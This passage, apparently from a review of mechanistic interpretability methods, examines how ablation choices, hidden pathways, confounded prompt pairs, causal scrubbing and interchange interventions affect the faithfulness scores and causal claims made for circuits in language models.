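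The average score also hides differences between prompts. Even with every choice fixed, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues point out that a good explanation should work about equally well on each example, not rely on errors that cancel out. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

The same choices can have different effects on another circuit. Miller and colleagues tested a four-layer transformer's circuit for predicting the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. Restricting the circuit to its specified token positions lowered its score, which suggests that its heads also do important work at positions its discoverers left out. The edge test gave much higher scores with mean ablation than with resample ablation, so researchers could have trusted the circuit more or less depending on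 which they used.

Miller and colleagues argue that a different test might have led Wang and colleagues to a different circuit. This is plausible, since people who find circuits by hand keep adding components until they are satisfied with the score. But nobody knows the right circuit in GPT-2, so the retest can't show which version of the score is most accurate.

### An edge that belongs to one correct circuit and not another

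Miller and colleagues also examined a small transformer compiled with Tracr, for which the right circuit is known. The transformer reads a list of letters and outputs, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

The model has two layers with one attention head each, but the program uses only the first MLP layer and the second head. One edge runs from the input directly to that head. The head uses this edge only to get the position of each letter.

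Suppose a researcher uses resample ablation, replacing the edge's activation with its value on another list, such as z, w, w, y, x. The letters differ, but the positions are still first to fifth, so the head receives the same positional information and the output doesn't change. The edge therefore doesn't belong in the smallest correct circuit. Zero ablation removes the positional information as well, which makes the output wrong, so under that method the circuit has to include the edge.

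This had already caused a misleading result. Arthur Conmy and colleagues had tested three automated search methods on this model and another compiled model. They treated the edges needed under zero ablation as the right answer, but the methods used or approximated resample ablation. All three appeared to miss part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues instead treated the edges needed under resample ablation as the right answer and changed two of the methods to score edges rather than nodes. All three then recovered the circuits perfectly.

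A benchmark can therefore penalise a method for correctly answering a different question. This could also affect tests that treat the GPT-2 circuit as the right answer, because Wang and colleagues found and evaluated it with their own choices of ablation.

### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is defined only once researchers specify the ablation and the metric. Zero ablation is appropriate if the circuit should include whatever makes GPT-2 predict a name, and mean ablation if it should include only the part that then selects the right one.

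One reply is that this doesn't make circuits arbitrary, because a clearly stated question determines which ablation to use. The compiled model supports this. A researcher who wants every connection the program needs in order to run should use zero ablation, which keeps the positional edge. If another researcher wants the connections that carry differences between lists, they should use resample ablation, which drops that edge. Both circuits are right, and the two researchers don't disagree about how the model works.

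The reply is weaker when the choice is between mean and resample ablation. Both remove what varies and keep what is constant, so either suits the question "how does the network pick the right name once it expects one?" To choose, the researcher has to say what the rest of the network should be doing. Resample ablation tests whether the circuit can still produce the right answer when everything else is processing another sentence, and mean ablation tests whether it can do so when everything else supplies an average. Li and Janson make the question precise by asking for the best performance the network could achieve without the ablated components. That question has one answer, but researchers can choose to ask a different one.

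The ablation partly defines the task when it determines which information the circuit must supply, but some of the variation in the retest doesn't come from a change of task. Replacement values averaged over too few prompts are noisy and probably still favour particular names, so the effect of the number of prompts looks like a measurement error that researchers can fix by averaging over more.

### Activations the network never produces

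All these arguments assume that the ablated network still works roughly as it normally does. But an ablation might put the network in a state that no prompt produces, and the score would then partly measure how the network behaves in that state.

Mixing activations from two prompts can easily produce an activation that the network would never produce itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and always lies within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. They prove that, among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this problem. Patching is therefore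 safe if every value of one coordinate can occur with every value of the others. This is unlikely in a network, because all the values come from the same prompt and tend to vary together.

Patching a whole head inserts an output that the head produces on some prompt, but the resulting sum in the residual stream may still be one that no single prompt produces. When a researcher ablates everything outside a circuit this way, the later layers receive contributions from two different prompts added together.

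Grant and colleagues measured how far three common interventions move activations in Llama language models. One adds the average difference between two kinds of prompt to an activation. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation into features and rebuilds it. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), looks for a direction in the activations that represents a chosen variable and swaps the value along it between prompts. In all three cases, the changed activations were further from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. None of these interventions ablates everything outside a circuit, so the results show that interventions commonly produce unnatural activations, but not how unnatural the activations are in a faithfulness test.

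### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An unusual activation doesn't always matter. Grant and colleagues call the divergence harmless if the unusual part doesn't affect the later layers. They call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind but affects the output after the intervention.

In a small constructed example, a network sorts activations into classes A and B. One unit fires only if the first two numbers in the activation add up to more than the last two. Class A activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), where the two sums are equal. Class B activations are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), where the first sum is smaller. The unit therefore never fires on a natural input.

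To turn B into A, a researcher adds the average difference between the classes, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first class B activation becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Its first two numbers add up to 1 and its last two to 0.5, so the unit fires and the network answers A, as predicted. But the units that normally produce this answer stay off, and the network reaches it by a route it otherwise never uses.

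A divergence can also have no effect in one context and change the answer in another. In an extended version of the example, a third answer normally appears only when a separate context value exceeds 1. After the intervention, it appears when that value exceeds 0.75, so a researcher who tested only lower values would miss the change.

Such effects don't matter if a researcher claims only that changing an activation is enough to change the answer, by whatever route. But researchers who propose a circuit usually claim that the network normally produces the answer this way, so the route matters.

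Grant and colleagues reduced the divergence in DAS by adding a training penalty that keeps the changed activations close to natural ones with the same values of the chosen variable. In a Llama model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering the method's accuracy. But the penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues had no general way to tell the two apart.

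### Can researchers detect the pernicious kind?

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested detectors by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit turns on only when its input exceeds the highest value that input reaches on any benchmark prompt, so the pathways have no effect on normal runs. After an intervention gives the expected answer, they switch the pathways off. If the answer changes back, the intervention succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

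The two tasks were choosing a verb that agrees with its subject and choosing "he" or "she". Three of the four kinds of planted pathway, when active, push at least some individual neurons outside their natural ranges. In the fourth, every neuron stays within its range and only the combination of their values is unusual.

The most obvious detector uses distance, since an activation far from all natural ones seems more suspicious. Another, which Grant and colleagues proposed, isolates the unusual part of the activation, adds it to natural activations and checks whether the output changes. Liu and Chen's own detector reruns the network while keeping each MLP neuron in the layers after the intervention within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer. It measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears. A variant first moves the later activations towards natural combinations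 of values.

The table shows how often each detector ranked a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one, where 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover both tasks and all four models.

| Detector | Some neurons leave their natural range | Only the combination is unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Grant and colleagues' test of the unusual part | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
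| Limiting later neurons to their natural ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, after moving towards natural combinations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance was often worse than chance because wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking adjustment change the answer, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. Choosing replacement values close to natural activations therefore does not guarantee that the network is working normally.

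Limiting the later neurons works much better when individual neurons leave their ranges. Some of that success is circular, because for one kind of pathway the limit switches off the planted units, and the researchers use almost the same procedure to decide whether the mechanism was wrong. The fourth kind of pathway is a harder test, and no detector was reliable on it across models and tasks.

Interventions optimised to give a particular answer seem especially likely to use hidden pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the three more visible kinds of planted pathway, those pathways supplied most of the preference for the answer in 81–100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task. Optimal ablation may have the same problem, since it also uses gradient descent to find activations that give a desired output. However, Liu and Chen did not test it, and a constant replacement is less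 able to use a hidden pathway than one that varies with the prompt.

Planted pathways don't show how common natural ones are. In unmodified models, Liu and Chen counted successes in which activity outside the natural ranges supplied more than the network's typical preference for an answer. At most 0.8% of successes passed this threshold when they patched whole activations, added average differences or used ordinary DAS. But when they barred DAS from the main directions in the activations, 49 of its 154 successes on the agreement task in Qwen2.5-7B passed, though without planted pathways they could not confirm that the mechanism was wrong.

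The low rates are evidence against pathways that push individual neurons out of range, because the same count detected 80–94% of planted cases of that kind. But it detected at most 2.6% of the cases in which only the combination was unusual. These experiments also changed an activation at only one layer and one position. A faithfulness test may replace thousands of edges at once, so unusual combinations have many more chances to arise.

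### Circuits under a different ablation

If a circuit captures how a network works, it should not depend entirely on the replacement values used to find it. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) provides some evidence on this. The method trains a small add-on to a language model so that a behaviour runs through fewer edges, while keeping most of the model's other abilities. During both the search and the main tests, every edge outside the circuit carries its activation from a matched corrupted prompt. Senthil Kumar avoids zero ablation because a drop in performance could then mean either that an edge mattered or that the network was processing an unfamiliar input.

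When Senthil Kumar rescored some of these circuits with mean ablation, the results varied widely. On the Python documentation task, a circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 92% accuracy, but circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0%. With averages in the other edges, these two circuits consistently ranked a wrong argument name above the right one. If they had only lost the information they needed, they would have scored about 25%, the rate for guessing among the task's four possible answers.

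Circuits from unmodified models were similarly sensitive when they left out a similar share of the edges. So the add-on's training, which teaches it to produce the right output with corrupted activations in the missing edges, doesn't seem to explain the sensitivity. The circuits from unmodified models that still worked under other kinds of ablation generally kept most of the network. Senthil Kumar therefore suggests that sensitivity grows with the number of ablated edges.

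The scores of smaller circuits would be expected to depend more on the ablation, because the more edges a researcher replaces, the more of the later layers' input consists of replacement values. This is inconvenient, since small circuits are the easiest to understand. The evidence is thin, with only three rescored circuits reported individually, all on one task. But rescoring a circuit with a different ablation takes little extra work once someone has found it, and a drop from near-perfect accuracy to 0% means the circuit was relying on the particular activations in the edges it supposedly did not need.

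## Confounding in the prompts and in the estimates

A confounder influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect, making them vary together even if neither affects the other. Medical researchers constantly worry about confounders because they can usually only observe a mediator, not set it. Researchers who patch a network set the mediator themselves, which removes the problem for any single prompt. The choice of prompts can still introduce confounding, as can estimates that rely on recorded activations.

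### What an intervention rules out

Suppose a neuron is active whenever a prompt is about politics. The network also writes more toxic text on political prompts, but the neuron has no effect on what the network writes. A researcher who only records activations will find that the neuron's activity is correlated with toxicity. If the researcher instead sets the neuron to zero on one political prompt, the output stays the same, which correctly shows that the neuron doesn't affect it.

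The intervention works because it stops the topic from controlling the neuron. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that setting a variable in a causal graph removes every edge leading into it. A network's causal graph is its computation graph, so researchers know all the edges. The network is also deterministic, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes, so no hidden variable can change the output once the prompt and intervention are fixed.

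This guarantee covers only the effect of swapping one activation for another on a given prompt, not what the swap represents. In patching, the new activation comes from another prompt and can reflect every difference between the two prompts.

### When a prompt pair changes two things

If the clean and corrupted prompts differ in topic, length or word order as well as in the property of interest, the total effect mixes several behaviours. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a patch may then restore the right answer for a reason unrelated to that property.

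Suppose only two parts of a network raise the logit of "Mary" relative to "John", and they don't interact. One adds 2 to the logit difference if "John" is repeated, and the other adds 3 if "Mary" is the second name in the opening clause. Two researchers each propose a different part as the circuit for detecting repeated names. On the clean prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the logit difference is 5.

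| | Corrupted prompt changes repetition and order | Corrupted prompt changes repetition only |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted prompt | "When Mary and John went to the store, Paul gave a drink to" | "When John and Mary went to the store, Paul gave a drink to" |
| Corrupted logit difference | 0 | 3 |
| Total effect | 5 | 2 |
| Score of the repetition circuit | 2/5 = 40% | 2/2 = 100% |
| Score of the order circuit | 3/5 = 60% | 0/2 = 0% |

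With the careless pair, the order circuit ranks first, although it has nothing to do with repetition. Holding the order fixed reverses the ranking. Neither column contains a measurement error, so adding more prompts like the careless pair would only make the researchers more confident in the wrong circuit.

A pair that changed only the order of the names would have a total effect of 3. The effects of the two separate changes add up to 5, the effect of changing both. If the parts did interact, the effect of repetition would depend on the order, so the researchers would have to say which order they held fixed.

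The corrupted prompt defines so much of the task that *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, fixes which altered inputs go with each prompt. This makes the comparison the same for every method, but it doesn't prevent confounding, because the prompts in a fixed pair can still differ in two ways at once.

### Circuits that fit one version of a task

All the sentences in a dataset can also share an incidental feature. If every sentence uses first names, or asks about the first item in a list, the search may return a circuit that works only for sentences with that feature. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested how common this is in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

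They wrote 32 versions of four tasks: indirect object identification, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, in which the model reads a list such as "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C" and says what one of the boxes contains. The versions differed in difficulty, wording or the kind of names they used. For each version, the researchers used 600 prompts to find a circuit made up of the top 5% of edges. They then scored this circuit on 200 prompts from another version and compared its score with that of the other version's own circuit. They counted a shortfall as a failure only if it was larger than resampling the test prompts would explain.

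Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of versions, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. On lists of eight boxes in Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first box scored 0.80 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth box. The circuit for the eighth box scored 0.93 on questions about that box.

One of the seven double failures is a real case of the reversal in the invented example. For GPT-2 small, it compares indirect object sentences with ordinary names to sentences about "Person X" and "Person Y".

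| Circuit found on | Score on ordinary names | Score on letters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Letters | 0.60 | 0.83 |

Rai and colleagues take the double failures as their strongest evidence that one task can involve several mechanisms. The one-way failures are harder to interpret, because the threshold for failure accounts for chance variation in the test prompts but not in the circuit search. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on sentences that name the giver first was tested on six other versions, and on four of them it scored higher than the circuit found on that version. On passive sentences, for example, it scored 0.85, while the circuit found on passive sentences scored 0.52. The simplest explanation is that the search worked poorly on passive sentences, not that GPT-2 processes them differently.

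Even in the seven pairs with double failures, the two circuits partly overlapped. The edges they shared made up 30–48% of all the edges in either circuit, compared with 58% for circuits found on two halves of the same version's prompts and 2.6% for random circuits.

The researchers also mixed prompts from different tasks on purpose. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, while the entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A circuit of the same size found on an equal mixture of the two scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Almost all of its edges came from one or both of the single-task circuits, so it looks like a combination of the two rather than a shared mechanism. With a cruder search method, two of nine task pairs did not show this effect, but the other cases are enough to show that a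 high score doesn't mean the prompts share one mechanism.

### Estimating effects without intervening

Researchers sometimes lack matched prompts for the behaviour they want to study, such as toxic replies to a varied collection of inputs. They can record the network's activations and estimate effects statistically, but then they face the same confounding problem as epidemiologists.

Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, tried to correct for confounding by conversation topic when identifying which MLP layers are responsible for toxic output. They worried that existing methods pick out layers that merely respond to toxic topics. In their causal graph, the question affects the toxicity of the response both directly and through a layer's activations. The topic is a confounder because it affects both the question and the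 response.

Their correction relies on weighting. Suppose a neuron with no effect on the output is active on 80 of 100 political prompts and 20 of 100 cooking prompts. The network gives toxic replies to 10% of the political prompts and 2% of the cooking prompts. When the neuron is active, 8.4% of replies are toxic, compared with 3.6% when it is inactive, so the neuron looks harmful. Weighting gives each prompt a weight of one divided by the share of prompts on its topic that have the neuron in the same state. Political prompts with the neuron active get a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and cooking prompts with it active get 1/0.2 = 5. Both topics then count equally whether the neuron is active or not, and the toxicity rate is 6% in both cases.

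Such weights can become enormous when a combination is rare, and a few prompts then dominate the result. Entropy balancing avoids this by looking for weights that remove the correlation and are otherwise as equal as possible:

minimise Σ wᵢ log wᵢ, subject to Σ wᵢgᵢ = 0, Σ wᵢ = 1 and wᵢ ≥ 0

Here wᵢ is the weight of prompt i, and gᵢ contains the products of its question and topic features, with each feature's average subtracted first. The minimised sum is smallest when all weights are equal, and the first constraint makes the weighted correlation between question and topic zero. In the neuron example, with the neuron's state in place of the question features, this gives the same relative weights as before.

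Fotouhi and colleagues weight the questions twice, first to balance them against topic alone and then against topic and a layer's activations together. They compare the two sets of weights to estimate how typical the layer's activations on one question would be of another. From this, they estimate how the toxicity rate would change if the question stayed the same but the layer responded as it does to the other question. They average this effect, which corresponds to the PIE, over many pairs of questions and cap the most extreme values. The method needs only one run per prompt and no patching.

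Fotouhi and colleagues applied the method to two language models, Bloomz (1.7 billion parameters) and Phi-3-mini, using a standard collection of prompts that tend to draw toxic replies. GPT-4 labelled the replies as toxic or not. Some MLP layers had much larger effects than others before the correction for topic, but the correction shrank these differences, especially in Bloomz. They conclude that toxicity is less localised than it appears, which would matter for attempts to remove it by disabling a few components.

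### Problems with the toxicity estimate

They measured topic very coarsely, by sorting the prompts into three clusters. In Bloomz, the toxicity rates in these clusters were 8.7%, 6.6% and 7.5%, so differences between the clusters could explain a gap of at most 2.1 percentage points between any two groups of prompts. In Phi-3-mini, the limit is 1.1 points. Either the clusters miss most of the influence of topic, or topic had little influence to correct for. In both cases, it is unclear why the correction should change the results much.

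The direct arrow from topic to response is also odd. A language model receives only the prompt, so the topic can affect the response only through the prompt. The arrow makes sense only because the analysis replaces each prompt with an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text and loses some of its content. But the clusters seem to come from the same embeddings, in which case no question appears under more than one topic.

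Toxic replies were also rare, making up 7.5% of Bloomz's replies and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's. A non-toxic reply counts as zero in the formula, so the estimate for every layer depends on this small share of the data.

A deeper problem is that networks violate positivity, the assumption that every combination of values the method compares could occur. *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) states a formal version, in which each possible value of the mediator must have a probability above zero for every treatment and background condition. This is often reasonable in medicine, since patients on the same drug take different amounts of aspirin. In a network, the prompt determines the mediator's value, so that value has a probability of 1 and all the others have a probability of 0.

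Fotouhi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and compress both the activations and the question embeddings to 25 numbers each, so that different questions are more likely to produce similar activations. This makes the weights less extreme but also discards information about the prompt that might be needed to remove the confounding.

*The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) analyses the same trade-off in studies of how a text's wording affects its readers. It proves that overlap, its term for the positivity assumption, disappears as a representation of the text reveals more about which treatment the text received. If a classifier can infer the treatment from the representation with an error rate of 1%, then at most 10% of texts can have an estimated chance of treatment between 10% and 90%. The remaining texts have almost no comparable texts in the other group. A layer's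 full activations usually reveal a great deal about the prompt, so they are close to the worst case for overlap.

Earlier layers can be confounders, as topic can. They influence both a later layer's activations and the output, because every layer reads from a residual stream that also flows past it (the recanting witness described earlier). Two layers that respond to the same prompts will have correlated activations, and balancing by topic can't show which one matters.

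Researchers could compare the corrected and uncorrected methods by ablating the layers each one selects and measuring which ablation reduces toxicity more. Fotouhi and colleagues leave this to future work and describe their experiments as preliminary. Their argument that topic can distort estimates from recorded activations is sound, but the experiments provide little evidence about how localised toxicity is in either model.

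Later studies have mostly continued this work on text rather than on a network's components. In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes* (2026), for example, the topic of a news story affects both whether a prompt asks for a formal headline and what the headline says. Adjusting for topic recovers the effect of asking for formality. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) uses features learned from a language model to adjust for confounders in simulated data. Neither paper reports the missing ablation test.

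### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

A condition that must hold for a measurement to support a causal claim is called an identification assumption. Economists usually state theirs near the start of a paper. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that interpretability researchers should do so too, and they list three assumptions behind activation patching:

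- Circuit completeness means that the components under study account for all the causal pathways.
- Pathway exclusivity means that patching doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits.
- Metric sufficiency means that the output measure reflects the property of interest.

Each of these assumptions can fail, as the examples of backup components, hidden pathways and unreproduced errors showed. The assumptions also don't require the clean and corrupted prompts to differ only in the property of interest. In the invented example, all three hold for the network as a whole, but the carelessly chosen pair of prompts still favours the wrong circuit.

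Lin and Liu, who argue that "validation is not identification," audited ten papers, including Wang and colleagues' paper on the GPT-2 circuit. None had a section on identification assumptions, but six discussed them in part and four not at all. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separately stating what that claim assumes, and three more did so in part.

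The audit is limited evidence. One person coded the ten papers, which Lin and Liu picked deliberately rather than at random. An extension to 30 papers used two coders, but they read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show whether the main text has a section on assumptions. The coders agreed 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, which is not much more than would be expected by chance.

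Researchers may also have considered an assumption without giving it a dedicated section. Lin and Liu credit Wang and colleagues' paper with only partial discussion, but readers learn more from its completeness tests, some of which the circuit failed, than they would have from a formal statement of the assumption.

Lin and Liu want every paper that makes a causal claim to say so in the abstract, number its assumptions, test or stress at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. They anticipate the objection that this would produce boilerplate and reply that reviewers should distinguish substantive statements from routine ones.

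Earlier in 2026, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues reached a milder verdict in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They attribute this to the field's immature terminology rather than to unreliable findings. In their view, patching supports a claim about average effects on the prompts tested, but not a claim to have found *the* circuit.

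*your causal variables are irreducibly subjective*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that causal methods need well-defined variables before they can be applied, and that choosing those variables involves judgement that a list of assumptions may not capture. The post recommends that researchers share their code and explain how they labelled their data.

### Designing the confounders out

The most direct remedy is a minimal pair, two prompts that differ only in the property of interest. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) gives a careful example in which a language model names the larger of two numbers. If the clean prompt contains 80 and 50 and the corrupted prompt contains 20 and 50, only one number changes, but the right answer switches from the first position to the second.

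The two prompts still differ in both the winning position and the presence of the value 80. Researchers separate these effects by comparing only the logits for 20 and 50 after patching a clean activation into the corrupted run. A patch that just copied in the old value would favour 80 and could not raise the score for 20. The patched model answered 20, the smaller number in the corrupted prompt, so the patch had changed which position the model treated as the winner.

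Minimal pairs miss any component that doesn't respond to the one difference, and they shrink interactions. Researchers can partly make up for this by using several corruptions. For multiple-choice questions, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) swaps either the symbol of the correct answer or its content. A component that matters for only one of these swaps probably handles only that part of the task. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) uses several kinds of corruption to study how a model learns from examples in its prompt, and keeps the number of tokens in each example the same so that length doesn't become a second difference.

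Researchers can also report a separate score for each version of the task, because an average depends as much on the mix of prompts as on the circuits. For example, if we average each circuit's two scores in the table of names and letters, weighting them by how common each kind of prompt is, the circuit found on ordinary names ranks first only if more than about two thirds of the prompts use ordinary names.

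This requires researchers to know which versions matter. When they don't, Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which edges seem important for each, then searching for a circuit in each group. In all seven cases where neither circuit transferred, this method largely separated the two versions without using their labels. In the other cases, it was not consistently better than splitting the prompts at random, so the groups are best treated as hypotheses to test.

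Statistical adjustment is most useful when researchers can't construct matched prompts, as with logs of real conversations. Neubrander and colleagues improve overlap by hiding the words that define the treatment before building the representation used for adjustment. In a product review, they would hide "loved" or "hated" but keep the words that show whether the product is a book or a film. In their simulations, this reduced bias compared with using the full text. A layer's activations contain no separate words to hide, so adjustment there can at most produce a shortlist of layers for researchers to ablate on prompts about the same topic.

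## Scoring explanations made of features and variables

A faithfulness score for a list of heads does not test what those heads represent. If Wang and colleagues had mislabelled the duplicate token heads in GPT-2 small, their 26-head circuit would have scored the same. To test the labels, researchers have to turn them into predictions about which activations can replace which others, or about how the model's answer should change when activations are swapped.

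### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests labels by replacing activations inside the circuit as well as outside it. The researcher writes the explanation as a smaller graph of quantities a person can understand, and matches each node to a part of the network. Two inputs count as equivalent for that part if the matching node has the same value on both. If the explanation is right, swapping in the part's activation from any equivalent input should preserve the behaviour.

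In one of its examples, a network reads three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the two results. Part C and the third number are supposed to be irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), the right answer is yes, and the test works backwards from the output:

1. Choose another input with the same answer, such as (8, 0, 4), and rebuild D's activation as it should be on that input. There, the first number passes the check and the second fails.
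2. Take A from any input whose first number passes, such as (4, 9, 2), and B from any input whose second number fails, such as (7, 1, 6).
3. While computing A, keep the 4 but take the other two numbers from a random input, since A is supposed to ignore them. Treat B the same way.
4. Take C from a random input, run D on the results, and check whether the network still answers yes.

The researcher repeats this for many inputs and measures how much of the network's performance remains. Ordinary resample ablation is the special case in which the hypothesis is only that certain parts are irrelevant.

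Redwood Research applied the test to a small transformer that checks whether a string of parentheses balances. It defined a score of 100% as the intact network's loss and 0% as the loss with shuffled labels. The hypothesis was that two heads check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, while a third checks that the nesting depth never goes below zero. When the hypothesis also described how the first two heads work, it scored 88%. When it described how the third head works instead, it scored 84%, and when it described all three, it scored 72%.

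More detailed explanations tend to score lower because each extra claim permits more replacements. The test of the most detailed version built each output from up to 51 different inputs. A vague explanation that scores 88% is therefore not necessarily better than a detailed one that scores 72%.

The method was more useful for improving a single explanation. In a two-layer model, certain attention heads perform induction, meaning they predict that whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token will follow it again. The standard explanation of these heads recovered only 35% of performance. The researchers then revised the explanation so that the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one, and added some routes through the first layer, which raised the score to 86%.

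Such a percentage is harder to interpret on its own. A few months later, one of the authors admitted to being "pretty confused" about this, because a middling score could mean that the explanation is basically wrong or just that it lacks many minor factors. In a later review, Buck Shlegeris, one of the authors, argued that explanations score badly because they really are unimpressive. He wants researchers to instead judge work on model internals by whether it helps with practical tasks.

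A high score can mislead too. As with ordinary faithfulness scores, an explanation can look complete when it leaves out components that oppose the right answer. Scrubbing can also reduce harmful noise. Two noise terms that each have a variance of 1 and always move together have a combined variance of 4, but sampling them from separate inputs lowers it to 2. The scrubbed network may then perform better because the explanation ignored a real correlation. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis wherever it would change the result most.

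The test also cannot separate two properties that always occur together in the data. In the indirect object sentences, the repeated name is always the subject of the second clause, so a head that tracks the subject would pass as a head that tracks repetition.

### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing uses only swaps that should leave the behaviour unchanged. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) also uses swaps that should change the answer in a predictable way. It compares the network with an algorithm a person can understand, matching each of the algorithm's variables to a set of neurons. An interchange intervention runs the network on a base input but gives a variable's neurons the values they have on a source input. The researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm and checks whether both give the same answer.

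Suppose a network adds three digits, a, b and c, and the proposed algorithm computes S = a + b and then S + c. The claim is that a group of neurons, H, holds S.

| | Input | S | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 6 |
| Source | (4, 5, 9) | 9 | 18 |
| Algorithm's prediction after the swap | (1, 2, 3) with S from the source | 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |

If H holds the sum, the network will output 12. But if H holds only the first digit, and the other two reach the output by another route, the swap will give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, which contradicts the claim. Both kinds of network add correctly on every ordinary input, so no test of their normal behaviour could tell them apart.

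Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. For the network that holds only the first digit, the outputs match only when the base and source inputs have the same second digit. Random digits match a tenth of the time, so the wrong explanation scores 10%.

This score depends on which swaps the researcher includes. If every source had the same second digit as its base, the wrong explanation would score 100%. Geiger and colleagues note that if the base and source are always the same input, the measure is ordinary accuracy. To find out what H holds, a researcher should therefore choose pairs on which rival explanations predict different answers.

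Their own example is a network that judges two pairs of shapes to be alike if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. They set the network's weights by hand to implement this algorithm, and the network and the algorithm agreed on every swap, including those that replaced both intermediate results at once. In a trained network, the algorithm was not apparent from the weights, but earlier work had found it by rotating the coordinates of the activations.

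### Mediation as a chain of three variables

Mediation analysis fits into this framework as a test of a very simple algorithm, in which the input affects a mediator, the mediator affects the output, and nothing else connects them:

input → H → output

Geiger and colleagues show that if a network has this structure, H fully mediates the effect of changing the input. Noising H in a clean run then gives the same output as the corrupted run, so the NIE equals the TE.

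In the network where H holds a + b, the clean input (4, 5, 3) gives 12 and the corrupted input (1, 2, 3) gives 6, so TE = 6. Noising H lowers the output from 12 to 3 + 3 = 6, so NIE is also 6 and H mediates the whole effect. The third digit still bypasses H, but this pair doesn't show that because the digit is 3 in both inputs. If the clean input is (4, 5, 9) instead, TE rises to 12 while NIE stays at 6, so H mediates only half the effect.

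In the three-variable chain, mediation doesn't specify what H represents, because the mediator's values are just the raw activations. If H held twice the sum, or the two digits separately, and the later layers used that information correctly, every effect would be the same. An interchange test also checks whether two inputs with the same sum are interchangeable at H. They would not be if H also carried something else that affects the output.

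### A test on networks built to be understood

In November 2025, OpenAI researchers published circuits that should have been unusually likely to pass such tests. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

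They wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed level of performance with every other node held at its average value over the training data. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting code. The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another registers which kind it is, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. Removing the circuits severely damaged the models' performance.

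The circuits still fall short of the standard set by causal scrubbing, which has two requirements. First, activations with the same supposed meaning must be interchangeable. Gao and colleagues tested a strict form of this by allowing each node only two values, and the circuits could then do only some of the tasks. Second, irrelevant nodes must be free to take any value they have in normal use. In early experiments, this requirement alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

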